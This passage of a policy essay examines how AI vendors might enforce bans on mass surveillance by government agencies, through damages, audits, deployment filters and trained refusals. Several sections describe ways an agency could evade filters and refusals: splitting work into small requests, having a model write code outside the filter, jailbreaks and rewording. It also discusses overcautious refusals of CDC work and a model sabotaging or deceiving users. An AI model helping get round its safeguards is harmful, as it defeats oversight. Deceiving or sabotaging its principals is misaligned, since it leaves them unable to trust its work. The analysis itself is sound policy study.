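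The company's weak finances reduced the award, because a judge imagining a negotiation has to consider each side's bargaining power. Its revenue was falling by about half each year, and the Navy was one of its most important customers for the program. The company also insisted on payment for every copy and put no separate value on the convenience of having the software available across the Navy, although the trial judge had found the argument for that value attractive. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, after more than eight years in court and two rounds of appeals (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*).

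In a more recent case involving larger sums, the software company 4DD had licensed a medical-records program to the Pentagon for 64 processor cores and 50 users. A contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies, and the trial court found that the government had exceeded the licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users. 4DD sought more than $5 billion, but the court awarded about $12.7 million. In July 2026, Judge Hughes (2026), in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*, set the award aside because the trial judge had counted the program's later cancellation against 4DD, which nobody could have foreseen when the copying began. He also rejected one part of the award as punitive, since the government does not pay punitive damages for infringement.

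The trial court may increase the award or reach the same figure. Wiley's lawyers warn in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) that even massive copying will not automatically lead to damages at contract rates. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* that 4DD has asked the full Federal Circuit to reconsider.

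### What a surveillance breach would be worth

Bitmanagement and 4DD could at least argue that the government should have bought more licences. But if an agency pays the normal price for a model and uses it for a forbidden purpose, the AI vendor has not lost a sale.

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. At the prices assumed earlier, profiling 10,000 protesters would cost $1,800 in model use. If the agency paid that bill, the vendor earned $1,800 more than if the agency had obeyed the restriction, so a court would probably award nominal damages, such as one dollar. The agency may have saved about $4 million by not using analysts, but the vendor generally cannot claim that saving because damages are based on the vendor's own loss.

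The vendor could lose business if the surveillance became public and customers blamed the vendor for it. To recover damages, it would have to prove how much it lost and that the breach caused the loss. Even then, courts often treat lost business with other customers as too remote to recover from the government.

A vendor could bring a copyright claim if it made the surveillance ban a condition of its licence, as the Flexera requirement was, but it would have to show that the agency copied something. If the model runs on the vendor's cloud servers and the agency only sends it prompts, the agency may not have copied anything. The claim is more plausible if the agency runs the model on its own computers, since loading software into memory can count as copying. The vendor would still have to show that copyright protects the model's weights, which is unsettled.

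The vendor would also have to connect the forbidden use to copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used bots in World of Warcraft broke the game's terms of use but did not infringe its copyright, because the rule against bots had nothing to do with copying. A ban on surveillance seems similarly unrelated to copying. The Federal Circuit does not have to follow that decision, but its reasoning is a serious obstacle.

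If the vendor overcame these obstacles, the court would have to imagine a negotiation over a licence for mass surveillance to set damages. Anthropic would presumably say it would not have sold one at any price, but that would not give the judge a figure, and the method assumes the parties would have made a deal. The government would point out that competitors accept "any lawful use" without charging extra for surveillance. Hughes allowed the trial judge to consider a cheaper program that could do only some of the same work, so a competitor's model could probably lower the price too. In 4DD's case, the trial judge had valued copies in computer memory at zero. If the vendor had registered its copyright in time, it could ask for minimum statutory damages instead, but these are $750 for each work.

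A contract could set a fixed sum for each breach, but courts would enforce it only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the likely harm to the vendor. Most of the harm from surveillance falls on the people under surveillance rather than the vendor. GSA's terms also strike out any licence language that would violate the Antideficiency Act by committing the government to pay future penalties.

### Proving the breach in secret

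A vendor also needs evidence, and the agency holds most of it. How much of the agency's use the vendor can see depends on how it supplies the model. In 4DD's case, the program's built-in tools for detecting copies posed a risk to secure government networks, so the government promised to monitor its own compliance. An official later ordered all the copies at a government test centre deleted while the two sides were negotiating over how many existed. The trial judge drew inferences against the government and imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions, but 4DD learned of the deletion only because it had already sued.

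In an intelligence case, the government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A judge has to examine the government's claim but usually defers to it. Some disputes go ahead with security-cleared lawyers. The government would have trouble claiming the privilege over an immigration agency's unclassified use of purchased data.

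*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) suggests that a vendor would get nothing if the privilege prevented a court from deciding its claim. The Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, blaming two contractors for delays. The contractors replied that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology, but the courts could not judge that defence because of state secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they were when they came to court, so neither could recover money from the other over the cancellation. If the same rule applied to a surveillance dispute, the agency would also keep its profiles.

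### The people under surveillance

The protesters have suffered the real injury, but they did not sign the contract. To enforce it, they would have to show that the vendor and the agency intended to give them legal rights, and agencies rarely accept terms that grant such rights. They could instead sue under the Constitution or a privacy statute. The contract would be of little help in that suit, but the suit could lead to an injunction, which a contract claim ordinarily cannot.

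Plaintiffs must establish standing before a federal court will hear their case, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they often spoke with foreigners whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing, because a future injury must be "certainly impending" and they were only guessing that the government would target their contacts and intercept their own conversations. The Court also held that they could not create standing by spending money on precautions, such as travelling to meet sources in person.

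Edward Snowden's leaks began a few months later and gave some plaintiffs the evidence they needed. One leaked document was a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the group had standing to sue and that the statute the government relied on did not authorise the collection. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, also persuaded an appeals court that it could challenge the NSA's monitoring of internet traffic. But in 2021 the same court dismissed that case because the state secrets privilege prevented the government from defending itself.

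The protesters may also have difficulty suing for damages over profiles that stay in an agency's files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims by the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had gone to other businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had no standing to seek damages over their inaccurate files, because the company had not sent those files to anyone. The protesters could reply that the agency intruded on their privacy by assembling the profiles, which is a different injury from an inaccurate record. That distinction seems reasonable, but they would first have to find out that the profiles exist, and an agency generally has no duty to tell people that it has bought their location records.

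### Why an agency might comply anyway

Since a court is unlikely to award much, a vendor has to rely mainly on pressure outside court. OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that the company has not disclosed the conditions for ending it, such as how much notice it must give or whether the Pentagon would first have a chance to correct the breach.

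Ending a contract over one forbidden use also withdraws the model from all the permitted work. Tillipman adds that the agency will already have done the surveillance by then. A threat to leave is most effective when the model is hard to replace, but the government then has more reason to resist. She cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. Declining to renew is safer for the vendor, but it may have to wait a year or more to do so.

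Publicity can work faster. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within days of a public backlash, and an agency found to be breaking such terms could face similar anger. But the vendor's employees may not be allowed to discuss classified work, and the vendor may worry that accusing a customer of spying would hurt its other government sales.

Congress can ask questions that a contractor cannot. Senator Wyden blocked the nomination of a new NSA director until the agency let him disclose that it was buying Americans' internet records. The NSA confirmed the purchases in a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, though he could not end them that way. A documented breach of contract would give a committee something more specific to investigate than general concern about AI.

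Officials may also comply because they consider the contract binding, even if nobody would sue. Agency lawyers review programmes before they start, and many would refuse to approve a use that the contract plainly forbids. Anthropic's restrictions clearly mattered to Pentagon officials, who spent months trying to remove two that they could probably have broken at little financial cost, and were prepared to lose a model they found useful. They may also have feared that Claude would refuse orders.

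This kind of compliance depends on clear wording, because a lawyer who would enforce a plain ban may read a vague one in the agency's favor. It also depends on whether analysts know about the ban, and those who reach Claude through another company's software may never see Anthropic's terms. The vendor could ask the agency to display the restriction in the software, train its analysts and require a lawyer's written approval for any bulk search involving Americans. These measures would probably prevent more breaches than a right to damages, although the agency would still be supervising itself.

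## What a vendor can see and block after deployment

Whether a vendor has to trust an agency to supervise itself depends mainly on whose computers run the model. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor receives every prompt before the model answers and can check it, block it or close the agency's account. If the agency runs its own copy on its own computers, the vendor learns only what the agency chooses to tell it.

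### Four places to run a model

| Where the model runs | Who sees the prompts | Who can filter or suspend use | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own cloud | The vendor, unless it has agreed not to look | The vendor | The vendor |
| A government cloud run by another company | The agency, and the cloud company if its contract allows | The cloud company, and the vendor only by arrangement | The vendor supplies new versions and the cloud company installs them |
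| A classified network | The agency and people it has cleared | The agency, and cleared vendor staff only by arrangement | The agency, which approves each version |
| The customer's computers, with open weights | The customer | The customer | The customer |

A vendor has the most control when its model runs in its own cloud, though customers often negotiate limits on that control. Under a "zero data retention" agreement, for example, the vendor processes prompts without storing them. Its filters can still check each prompt as it arrives, but the vendor cannot later search a month of prompts for a pattern.

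Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent agencies separate data centres that meet government security rules, and offer other developers' models there. The cloud company runs the model and generally doesn't share customers' prompts with the developer. It can withdraw services from a customer, as Microsoft did in 2025 with some services used by an Israeli military unit, but normally to enforce its own terms rather than the developer's.

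A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet. New software has to pass a security review, and very little information leaves the network, so a vendor's engineers can't monitor the model from their own offices. Any cleared vendor staff working inside see only what the agency lets them see.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control of how the model is used. The customer can run the model without contacting the developer and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, under a licence that doesn't forbid any particular use. Open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but an agency may not need the best model to turn a month of location records into a profile.

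### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, beginning in March 2025. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in a deployment ended when it provided the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts, or read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor assigned to them, so its ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term.

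Anthropic could not add a technical control later, because it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Updating Claude, unlike updating ordinary software, requires training a new model to replace the old one. Before anyone uses the replacement for real work, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble that work and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

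Anthropic can see little of how the military uses its tools. When Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used them in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, Biddle reports. The Anthropic executive whose question about the Maduro raid alarmed the Pentagon had reportedly put it to Palantir.

The same facts helped Anthropic in court. Emil Michael had justified the supply chain risk designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no such "kill switch", according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The California court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could have interfered in this way. A vendor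 that cannot disable or change its model during a military operation usually cannot interrupt unlawful or forbidden surveillance either.

Anthropic could still withhold its next model. The Pentagon's existing version would keep working as well as before, but it would soon fall behind competitors' models. Withholding the new model might, over months, persuade an agency to settle a dispute, but it would not stop an analyst from profiling a crowd in the meantime.

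### OpenAI's promise of technical control

OpenAI presented its February agreement as a remedy for this weakness. It said other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, while its own agreement had several layers of protection. The Pentagon would get the models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters, monitoring and access controls around its models). It would run and update classifiers, programs that sort prompts or answers into categories such as permitted and forbidden. Cleared engineers would work with the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

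If the arrangement works as described, it could restrict surveillance more than Anthropic's contract did. Tillipman suggests that OpenAI's control over deployment may limit use more tightly in practice than the written terms Anthropic sought, even though OpenAI's contract permits broader use. Amodei, however, called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published, though he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company.

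A "cloud-only" deployment rules out putting a copy of the model on a drone, but it does not settle who operates the cloud. A classified network can contain its own cloud, and OpenAI's ordinary servers cannot receive prompts from that network. OpenAI's filters would have to run inside the network, and only people with security clearances could read the alerts. OpenAI could update the filters only as quickly as the Pentagon let new software in. If each change needed weeks of security review, OpenAI would be slow to block new ways of evading the filters.

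Under the 27 February amendment that Biddle obtained, the engineers are to help government employees set up and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". An engineer in this role, which is mainly support, may well notice a forbidden project while helping with it. But OpenAI has not said publicly whether that engineer could stop the work or report it to anyone at the company who lacks a security clearance.

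Little has emerged since March about how this works in practice. OpenAI signed before its models were ready for classified networks, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi). OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan promised to explain the contract more fully but then told a critic that she was not obliged to share its language, The Intercept (2026) reported. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might answer many of these questions, but the Pentagon blacked it out.

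More is known about OpenAI's unclassified work. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's internal platform, which serves 3 million people. On 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of tools approved for unclassified work, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Security testing mainly shows whether a system protects the government's data. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published how often the filters have blocked a request or whether they have ever caught an attempt at surveillance.

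### What a filter could detect

Suppose the agency in the earlier example sends the model 10,000 requests, each containing one protester's movements, purchases and public posts. Any one request could look like legitimate work, such as a Pentagon background check on someone who has applied for a security clearance and consented to the review. A filter that checks one prompt at a time can't determine whether the agency bought the records or had a warrant for them, and often can't determine whether the person is American.

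The number of requests is more revealing. Suppose Pentagon staff send a million requests a day, and a filter flags 90 per cent of surveillance profiles but also 1 per cent of everything else. If the agency profiles all the protesters in one day, the filter correctly flags 9,000 requests and wrongly flags 9,900. A reviewer would soon notice thousands of nearly identical prompts about people who were all in the same park. But if officials profile only 50 activists they dislike, the filter produces 45 correct flags among about 10,000 false ones, and the reviewer may never reach them.

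A filter is therefore better at catching mass surveillance than the abuse of a few people. This favours OpenAI's approach, since its filters could miss many prompts and still reveal a large programme. The advantage shrinks if the agency spreads the work over many accounts and weeks, and disappears if nobody keeps the prompts long enough to compare them.

An agency can also do much of the work without passing it through the filter. It might ask the model to write a program that finds where each phone spends the night and matches the address to property records. OpenAI's filter would receive only an ordinary programming request with no personal data in it. The agency could then run the program on its own computers, as often as it liked, and identify everyone in the park without sending the model another prompt. It would need the model again only to read the posts and write the profiles. A filter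 also can't stop the agency from buying the data in the first place. In Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Mulligan conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", though she maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

Officials might also try to trick the filters with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that they could find universal jailbreaks for all AI systems, according to Transformer. For mass surveillance, a jailbreak would have to work thousands of times without anyone noticing. Using one would also weaken the agency's legal position. OpenAI's March amendment forbids "intentional" surveillance of Americans, and an official who had disguised 10,000 requests would struggle to argue that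 the surveillance was incidental.

### When a filter blocks a lawful use

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes" but says it kept full discretion over filters that might block some of those uses. Tillipman, quoted in Transformer, asks which provision takes precedence if the filters block a lawful use. The answer depends on contract language that OpenAI has not released.

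OpenAI's published wording gives each side an argument. It makes the Pentagon's use subject to the law, to "operational requirements" and to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could say that its safety stack is one of those protocols, so the Pentagon never had a right to use the model without it. The Pentagon could reply that a filter OpenAI wrote last month is not "well-established", and that the same list includes "operational requirements". If the contract separately gives OpenAI full discretion over the safety stack, OpenAI has the better argument, because courts usually prefer a specific term to a general one, though an order-of-precedence clause could reverse that.

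If the March amendment forbids profiling the protesters, blocking it would cause no conflict, since the filter would only be enforcing the contract. Disputes are more likely over mistakes and grey areas. For example, a filter that looks for bulk searches of Americans' records might also block a lawful search for foreign spies, because the two can look alike.

When a vendor's filter blocks a use, the agency has to ask the vendor to change the filter, find a way around it or use another model, even if the contract permits that use. But blocking a use that the contract permits may put the vendor in breach.

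The Pentagon can also pressure the vendor to loosen the filter. Transformer doubts that OpenAI would refuse a request from a department willing to punish companies that defy it. Biddle reports that, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed a contract term seeking "minimal refusal rates" and the company had it removed. This is some evidence that OpenAI would refuse, but it happened during negotiations, when OpenAI could have walked away more easily than after the military had come to depend on its models.

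Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites The Information. Google could therefore have to remove a filter even after it detected a forbidden search.

### Checking use without giving the vendor secrets

Agencies have good reasons to keep vendors from reading their prompts, which may describe an operation or contain someone's medical records. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) explained that GSA's proposed contract clause required "eyes off" handling of government data. Even a record of how an agency uses a model can reveal what the agency is working on. Tillipman pointed out in Lawfare that GSA's June revision did not define "government usage context", a phrase that determined what vendors could do with what they learned from federal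 use. A vendor may therefore need someone else to check whether an agency is following its restrictions.

The agency would first have to keep a log. For each large job, it could record who ran it, how many people's records the model read, where the records came from, whether they concerned Americans and what legal authority the user claimed. A user could lie, but the log would contain the false statement and an investigator could find it there.

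The log also has to be hard to alter, since an agency might delete evidence during a dispute, as happened in the 4DD case. Each entry could carry a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing or deleting an old entry would then change every later fingerprint. Each week, the agency could send the vendor only the latest fingerprint, which would reveal nothing about the prompts. In a dispute, a cleared auditor could recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with those the vendor had received to check that the log had not been altered. This check would not reveal jobs that the agency never logged, so the software should make the entries automatically.

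Reviewers inside government have found abuses by examining sensitive records without showing them to a company. Justice Department officials who checked the FBI's searches of communications collected under Section 702 concluded that the bureau had improperly searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of 2020. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought and used phone-location data. In both cases, the reviewers reported long after the searches had taken place.

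The Pentagon's inspector general could do the same for AI, perhaps starting with the prompts with the highest risk scores on Claude Gov. But a vendor can't order an inspector general to investigate. The defence secretary can stop an audit involving intelligence or sensitive operations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

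A vendor with enough bargaining power could instead ask for an independent auditor with the necessary clearances, chosen in advance by both sides. The auditor would examine the log and a sample of prompts, then tell the vendor only whether the agency had complied and, if not, roughly how many people the breach affected. If the auditor found a breach, the contract could let the vendor suspend that kind of work. The contract would also have to bar the agency from classifying the finding, or the vendor might never receive it.

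## Whether refusals by the model itself matter

If a vendor cannot see an agency's prompts, its only remaining control is how it trained the model. Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems, but the model keeps any tendency to refuse to profile people that Anthropic trained into it. That tendency affects every analyst who uses the model, including those who have never read the contract.

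### How developers train a refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. It will then continue almost anything, including a dossier. The developer next trains it on example conversations, including some with requests it should decline. After that, the model writes several answers to the same request, and people or other models judge which one best fits the developer's guidelines. Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the chosen one more likely.

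Anthropic bases much of this on a document it calls Claude's constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from the model. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results.

Training only makes refusal more likely, so a model may refuse a request and then accept a reworded version of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from its guidelines, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can learn to give the right answers for a reason that fails in other situations.

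If an agency breaks a contract, the vendor has to find out, complain and perhaps sue. A refusal by the model comes before it has produced a profile of someone, and it needs no lawsuit. It also applies to analysts who get the model through a prime contractor that never passed on the vendor's usage policy. But the model's refusals do not automatically match the contract, so it may refuse work that the vendor agreed to allow or do work that the vendor forbade. Anthropic also cannot add a refusal to a deployed model after learning of a misuse.

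### What the published guidelines say about surveillance

In the October 2025 version of its guidelines, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised that its models should never facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance" in any deployment. However, this promise is in an introduction that is written mainly for human readers and does not define mass surveillance.

OpenAI instructs its model not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. Neither users nor software developers can switch this rule off. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for the home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company, and the model should decline.

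Another rule makes an exception for material the user supplies. The model should comply with limited requests to summarise, classify or reformat it, and should assume the user has the right to provide it. For example, it may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the information can do little extra harm with a rearranged copy.

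That is sensible for a directory but not for the 10,000 protesters in the earlier example. The agency already has their location records, and the harm comes from working out who they are and what they believe. One limit on the exception might help. The model should output only material from the user's input and should not infer missing parts of disallowed content. On a strict reading, it could put the protesters' movements in a table but could not deduce their religion. The model would have to distinguish between the two during a task that looks like ordinary summarising.

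The Spec also requires the model to refuse when a user reveals an intention to do something illicit, but the agency's project may be lawful. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should usually assume it is good. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it would not ask an analyst why he wanted the profiles.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should now consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and use context to understand what people intend. Both changes could make a model more likely to object to profiling a crowd. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its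 Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which would not help a model with a request this ambiguous.

Anthropic relies less on rules and more on explaining its reasons, so that its model, Claude, can apply them to cases nobody listed. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme dangers, such as biological weapons. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and says Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on what current law requires. This gives Claude a reason to decline some legal surveillance. Claude still has to judge whether a particular project is illegitimate, and reasonable people disagree about cases such as buying location data to find terrorists.

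Government models may refuse less than general-access ones. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. It does not name them, but Claude Gov is probably one. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised that the models refused less often when handling classified information. Intelligence work would probably need this, because an analyst may need them to translate an intercepted message about a bomb. Depending on how Anthropic trained the models, the same change could also make them more willing to analyse personal records.

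### The CDC incident

The commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, but those refusals had nothing to do with surveillance. Public health officials routinely ask about dangerous pathogens, and developers train public models to be cautious about that subject, so the model may have treated experts like anonymous members of the public.

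Anthropic worked to remove the refusals and told the Pentagon in an email during the contract negotiations that the problem was "almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

The government nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly in the litigation. It gave four reasons for the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic: the incident, the usage restrictions, the company's questioning of the Pentagon's position, and an executive's question about a military operation. The court replied that the government had identified no concrete basis for believing that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with the Pentagon's work.

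The incident offers some encouragement to anyone who wants models to refuse surveillance, because the refusals held up an agency's work without a lawsuit and the vendor heard about it when the agency wanted them removed. If an agency complained that Claude would not profile protesters, Anthropic would learn of a project it could not have detected otherwise. But an agency with something to hide could keep quiet and try another method. The incident also shows that a refusal lasts only as long as the vendor is willing to defend it. Anthropic had no reason to defend refusals that obstructed disease control, and a vendor that needed the government's business might give way on surveillance too.

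### The argument from many hands

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and more than 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. A government that wanted to watch its whole population needed many people to do it, and any of them could refuse, work slowly or leak information.

A model reduces the number of people needed. If each profile takes four hours, as assumed earlier, about 240 analysts would need a month to profile the 10,000 protesters. Suppose each analyst has a 1 per cent chance of objecting strongly enough to tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 91 per cent. If three people run the same project with a model, the chance is about 3 per cent. Real analysts influence one another, and agencies choose whom to hire, so these figures only illustrate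 how having fewer staff makes a report less likely.

The Army surveillance behind *Laird v. Tatum* became public when Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, described it in a magazine in January 1970. By his account, it involved nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials whose help it would once have needed. Anthropic makes the same argument in its constitution for Claude, where it worries that replacing those people with AI would remove a check on power. It wants Claude to refuse where some of them might have refused.

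Reluctant engineers can also check government surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post written during the dispute, considers what would happen if the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to make "unwilling scientists" build a surveillance programme. The Pentagon would look authoritarian and get bad publicity, which the post regards as the system working properly. This check depends on the government needing the engineers. Once they have handed over a model that can do the work, their objections matter much less, unless they have trained it to refuse.

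History also gives reason to doubt that employees' refusals will limit surveillance. Most of the Stasi's staff did their jobs, and the NSA collected Americans' phone records for years before Edward Snowden disclosed it. Refusal is an even weaker check when the work is lawful. Federal law protects a civil servant who refuses an order that would require breaking the law, but someone who merely finds a lawful order repugnant may have to resign or accept discipline. That risk probably confined most refusals to matters people felt strongly about. A model doesn't face that risk, so its developer has to decide how readily it should refuse.

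A refusing model also cannot do everything that a refusing analyst could. An agency can replace the analyst, but it cannot undo what he tells a journalist. When a model declines a prompt on a classified network, only the person who typed the prompt learns of the refusal.

A thousand copies of one model will make much the same judgement, whereas 240 analysts each make their own. If the developer has trained the refusal well, the agency cannot get around it by trying another copy. But if an official finds a wording that gets past the refusal, it will probably work on every copy.

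A narrower proposal is to train models to obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of laws, particularly when they work for the government. Such an agent should refuse to record everyone's phone calls without a court order, but it would not refuse to build profiles from purchased data if the law permits them.

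If the law is unsettled, the agent also needs someone's interpretation of it. An agent that deferred to government lawyers would have accepted their secret theory that records of almost every domestic call were "relevant" to an investigation. An agent might be more useful in applying the Privacy Act's restriction on records of First Amendment activity, because it could at least ask which exception covers a list of protesters.

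### What a model cannot tell from a request

OpenAI acknowledges that a model "rarely knows" a user's full situation or what the user will do with its answers. If an agency submits its files one at a time, the model has no more evidence of the project's scale than a filter that checks single prompts does.

A model that works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, has more information on which to base a refusal. If an analyst gives it the whole folder and asks it to identify everyone who was in the park, the request reveals the scale and purpose of the work. Refusals are therefore most effective against officials who delegate the most. An official who expects a refusal can divide the work into smaller requests, though this is less convenient.

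The model also cannot check a claim of authority. An analyst may type that a judge has approved the search or that everyone in the file has consented. If the model accepts such statements, it will help users who lie, but if it demands proof that it cannot verify, it will refuse honest users, and there may be many of them. The Pentagon continuously checks records on more than three million people who hold security clearances and have consented to this vetting.

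Even a high refusal rate may not protect a crowd. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of requests for such profiles, at random, and the agency's program resubmits each refused file. After 22 rounds, the agency would have about 9,000 of the 10,000 profiles. At the earlier prices, this would cost about $14,000, compared with $1,800 if the model never refused and $4 million for analysts. Actual refusals are not random, so the model might reject some files every time, but the agency could reword those requests.

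Refusals, like filters, cannot stop the agency from identifying the protesters with ordinary software. If the model refused every request, the agency would lack only the accounts of each person's religion, politics and friends, which used to cost the most to compile.

Finally, a customer can choose another model or adapt one. NOTUS reported that when the health department, which includes the CDC, told its staff to stop using Claude, they could still use ChatGPT and Gemini. But an employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that nothing could replace Claude for serious scientific work. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised the same concerns.

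### How to measure refusals

A published guideline sets out what a developer wants, but only testing can show how often a model refuses. General tests are a start, such as the set OpenAI released in March 2026, which is designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better, partly because it judged the older ones by more recent rules.

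A few examples can show that a model ignores a rule altogether, but they are too few to estimate how many of 10,000 requested profiles it would write. Even if a model refused all 100 test requests, the true share of such requests it would fulfil could be as high as about 3 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would write about 300 of the 10,000 profiles on the first attempt.

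A test of whether models refuse surveillance should compare tasks that differ only in their purpose. Researchers could invent records for 10,000 people and ask a model to identify them and describe their habits and contacts. In one version, the people would be protesters whom nobody suspects of a crime. In a second, they would be missing after a hurricane, and in a third, they would have consented to a security review. A model that refused all three equally often would be reacting to personal data in general, and would hinder agencies doing legitimate work.

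The researchers should also vary how they give the model the job, such as by submitting one file at a time, submitting batches of 100, or handing the whole project to an agent. They could test each method with and without a claim that a judge had approved the work. They should retry each refusal and reword the request, as a determined official would. The main result should be the number of finished profiles and the time and money they took, because an agency could still get nearly everything it wanted from a model that often refuses single prompts.

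The invented records would have to be convincing, because models sometimes behave better when a scenario looks like a test. Results for the public version of Claude might not hold for Claude Gov. The Pentagon is well placed to run the test, since it already evaluates each new Claude model before approving it. But its testers have more reason to look for refusals that hinder them than for surveillance the model would assist.

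### Declining and obstructing

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary, told CNBC in March that the department could not accept a vendor with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model", according to BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*. A trained preference is harder to inspect than a contract term, which can at least be negotiated, and nobody can discipline a model for its preference or call it before Congress. It seems wrong for a company's training choices to determine whether officials can carry out a lawful order.

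OpenAI has a similar concern about its own power. It does not train its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. But it does impose some limits that no customer can override.

Michael's objection is strongest when the refusal comes as a surprise. Before an agency buys a model, it needs to know what the model will refuse to do, especially if soldiers will rely on it. A vendor can meet that need by disclosing the refusals and letting the agency test for them. GSA's abandoned ban on refusals would have gone further, because it also covered vendor policies that the agency knew about and could have planned around.

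Declining to help also differs from overruling an order. When a model declines, the order stands, the agency keeps its records, and a person or another program can do the work. A model would obstruct the agency if it pretended to comply and wrote false profiles, or if it deleted the location data. Anthropic makes this distinction in the constitution, which allows Claude to be a conscientious objector but not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. The California court likewise distinguished a vendor's open insistence on its terms from covert subversion of a system.

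The difference narrows when there is no time to find a substitute. If a model refused to analyse radar tracks during a missile attack, the commander would care little that it refused politely and openly. Profiling protesters from a month of purchased records is less urgent. If a model refused to do it, the agency could still assign analysts, who would take longer and could raise objections of their own.

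## Earlier refusals by technology companies, and what followed

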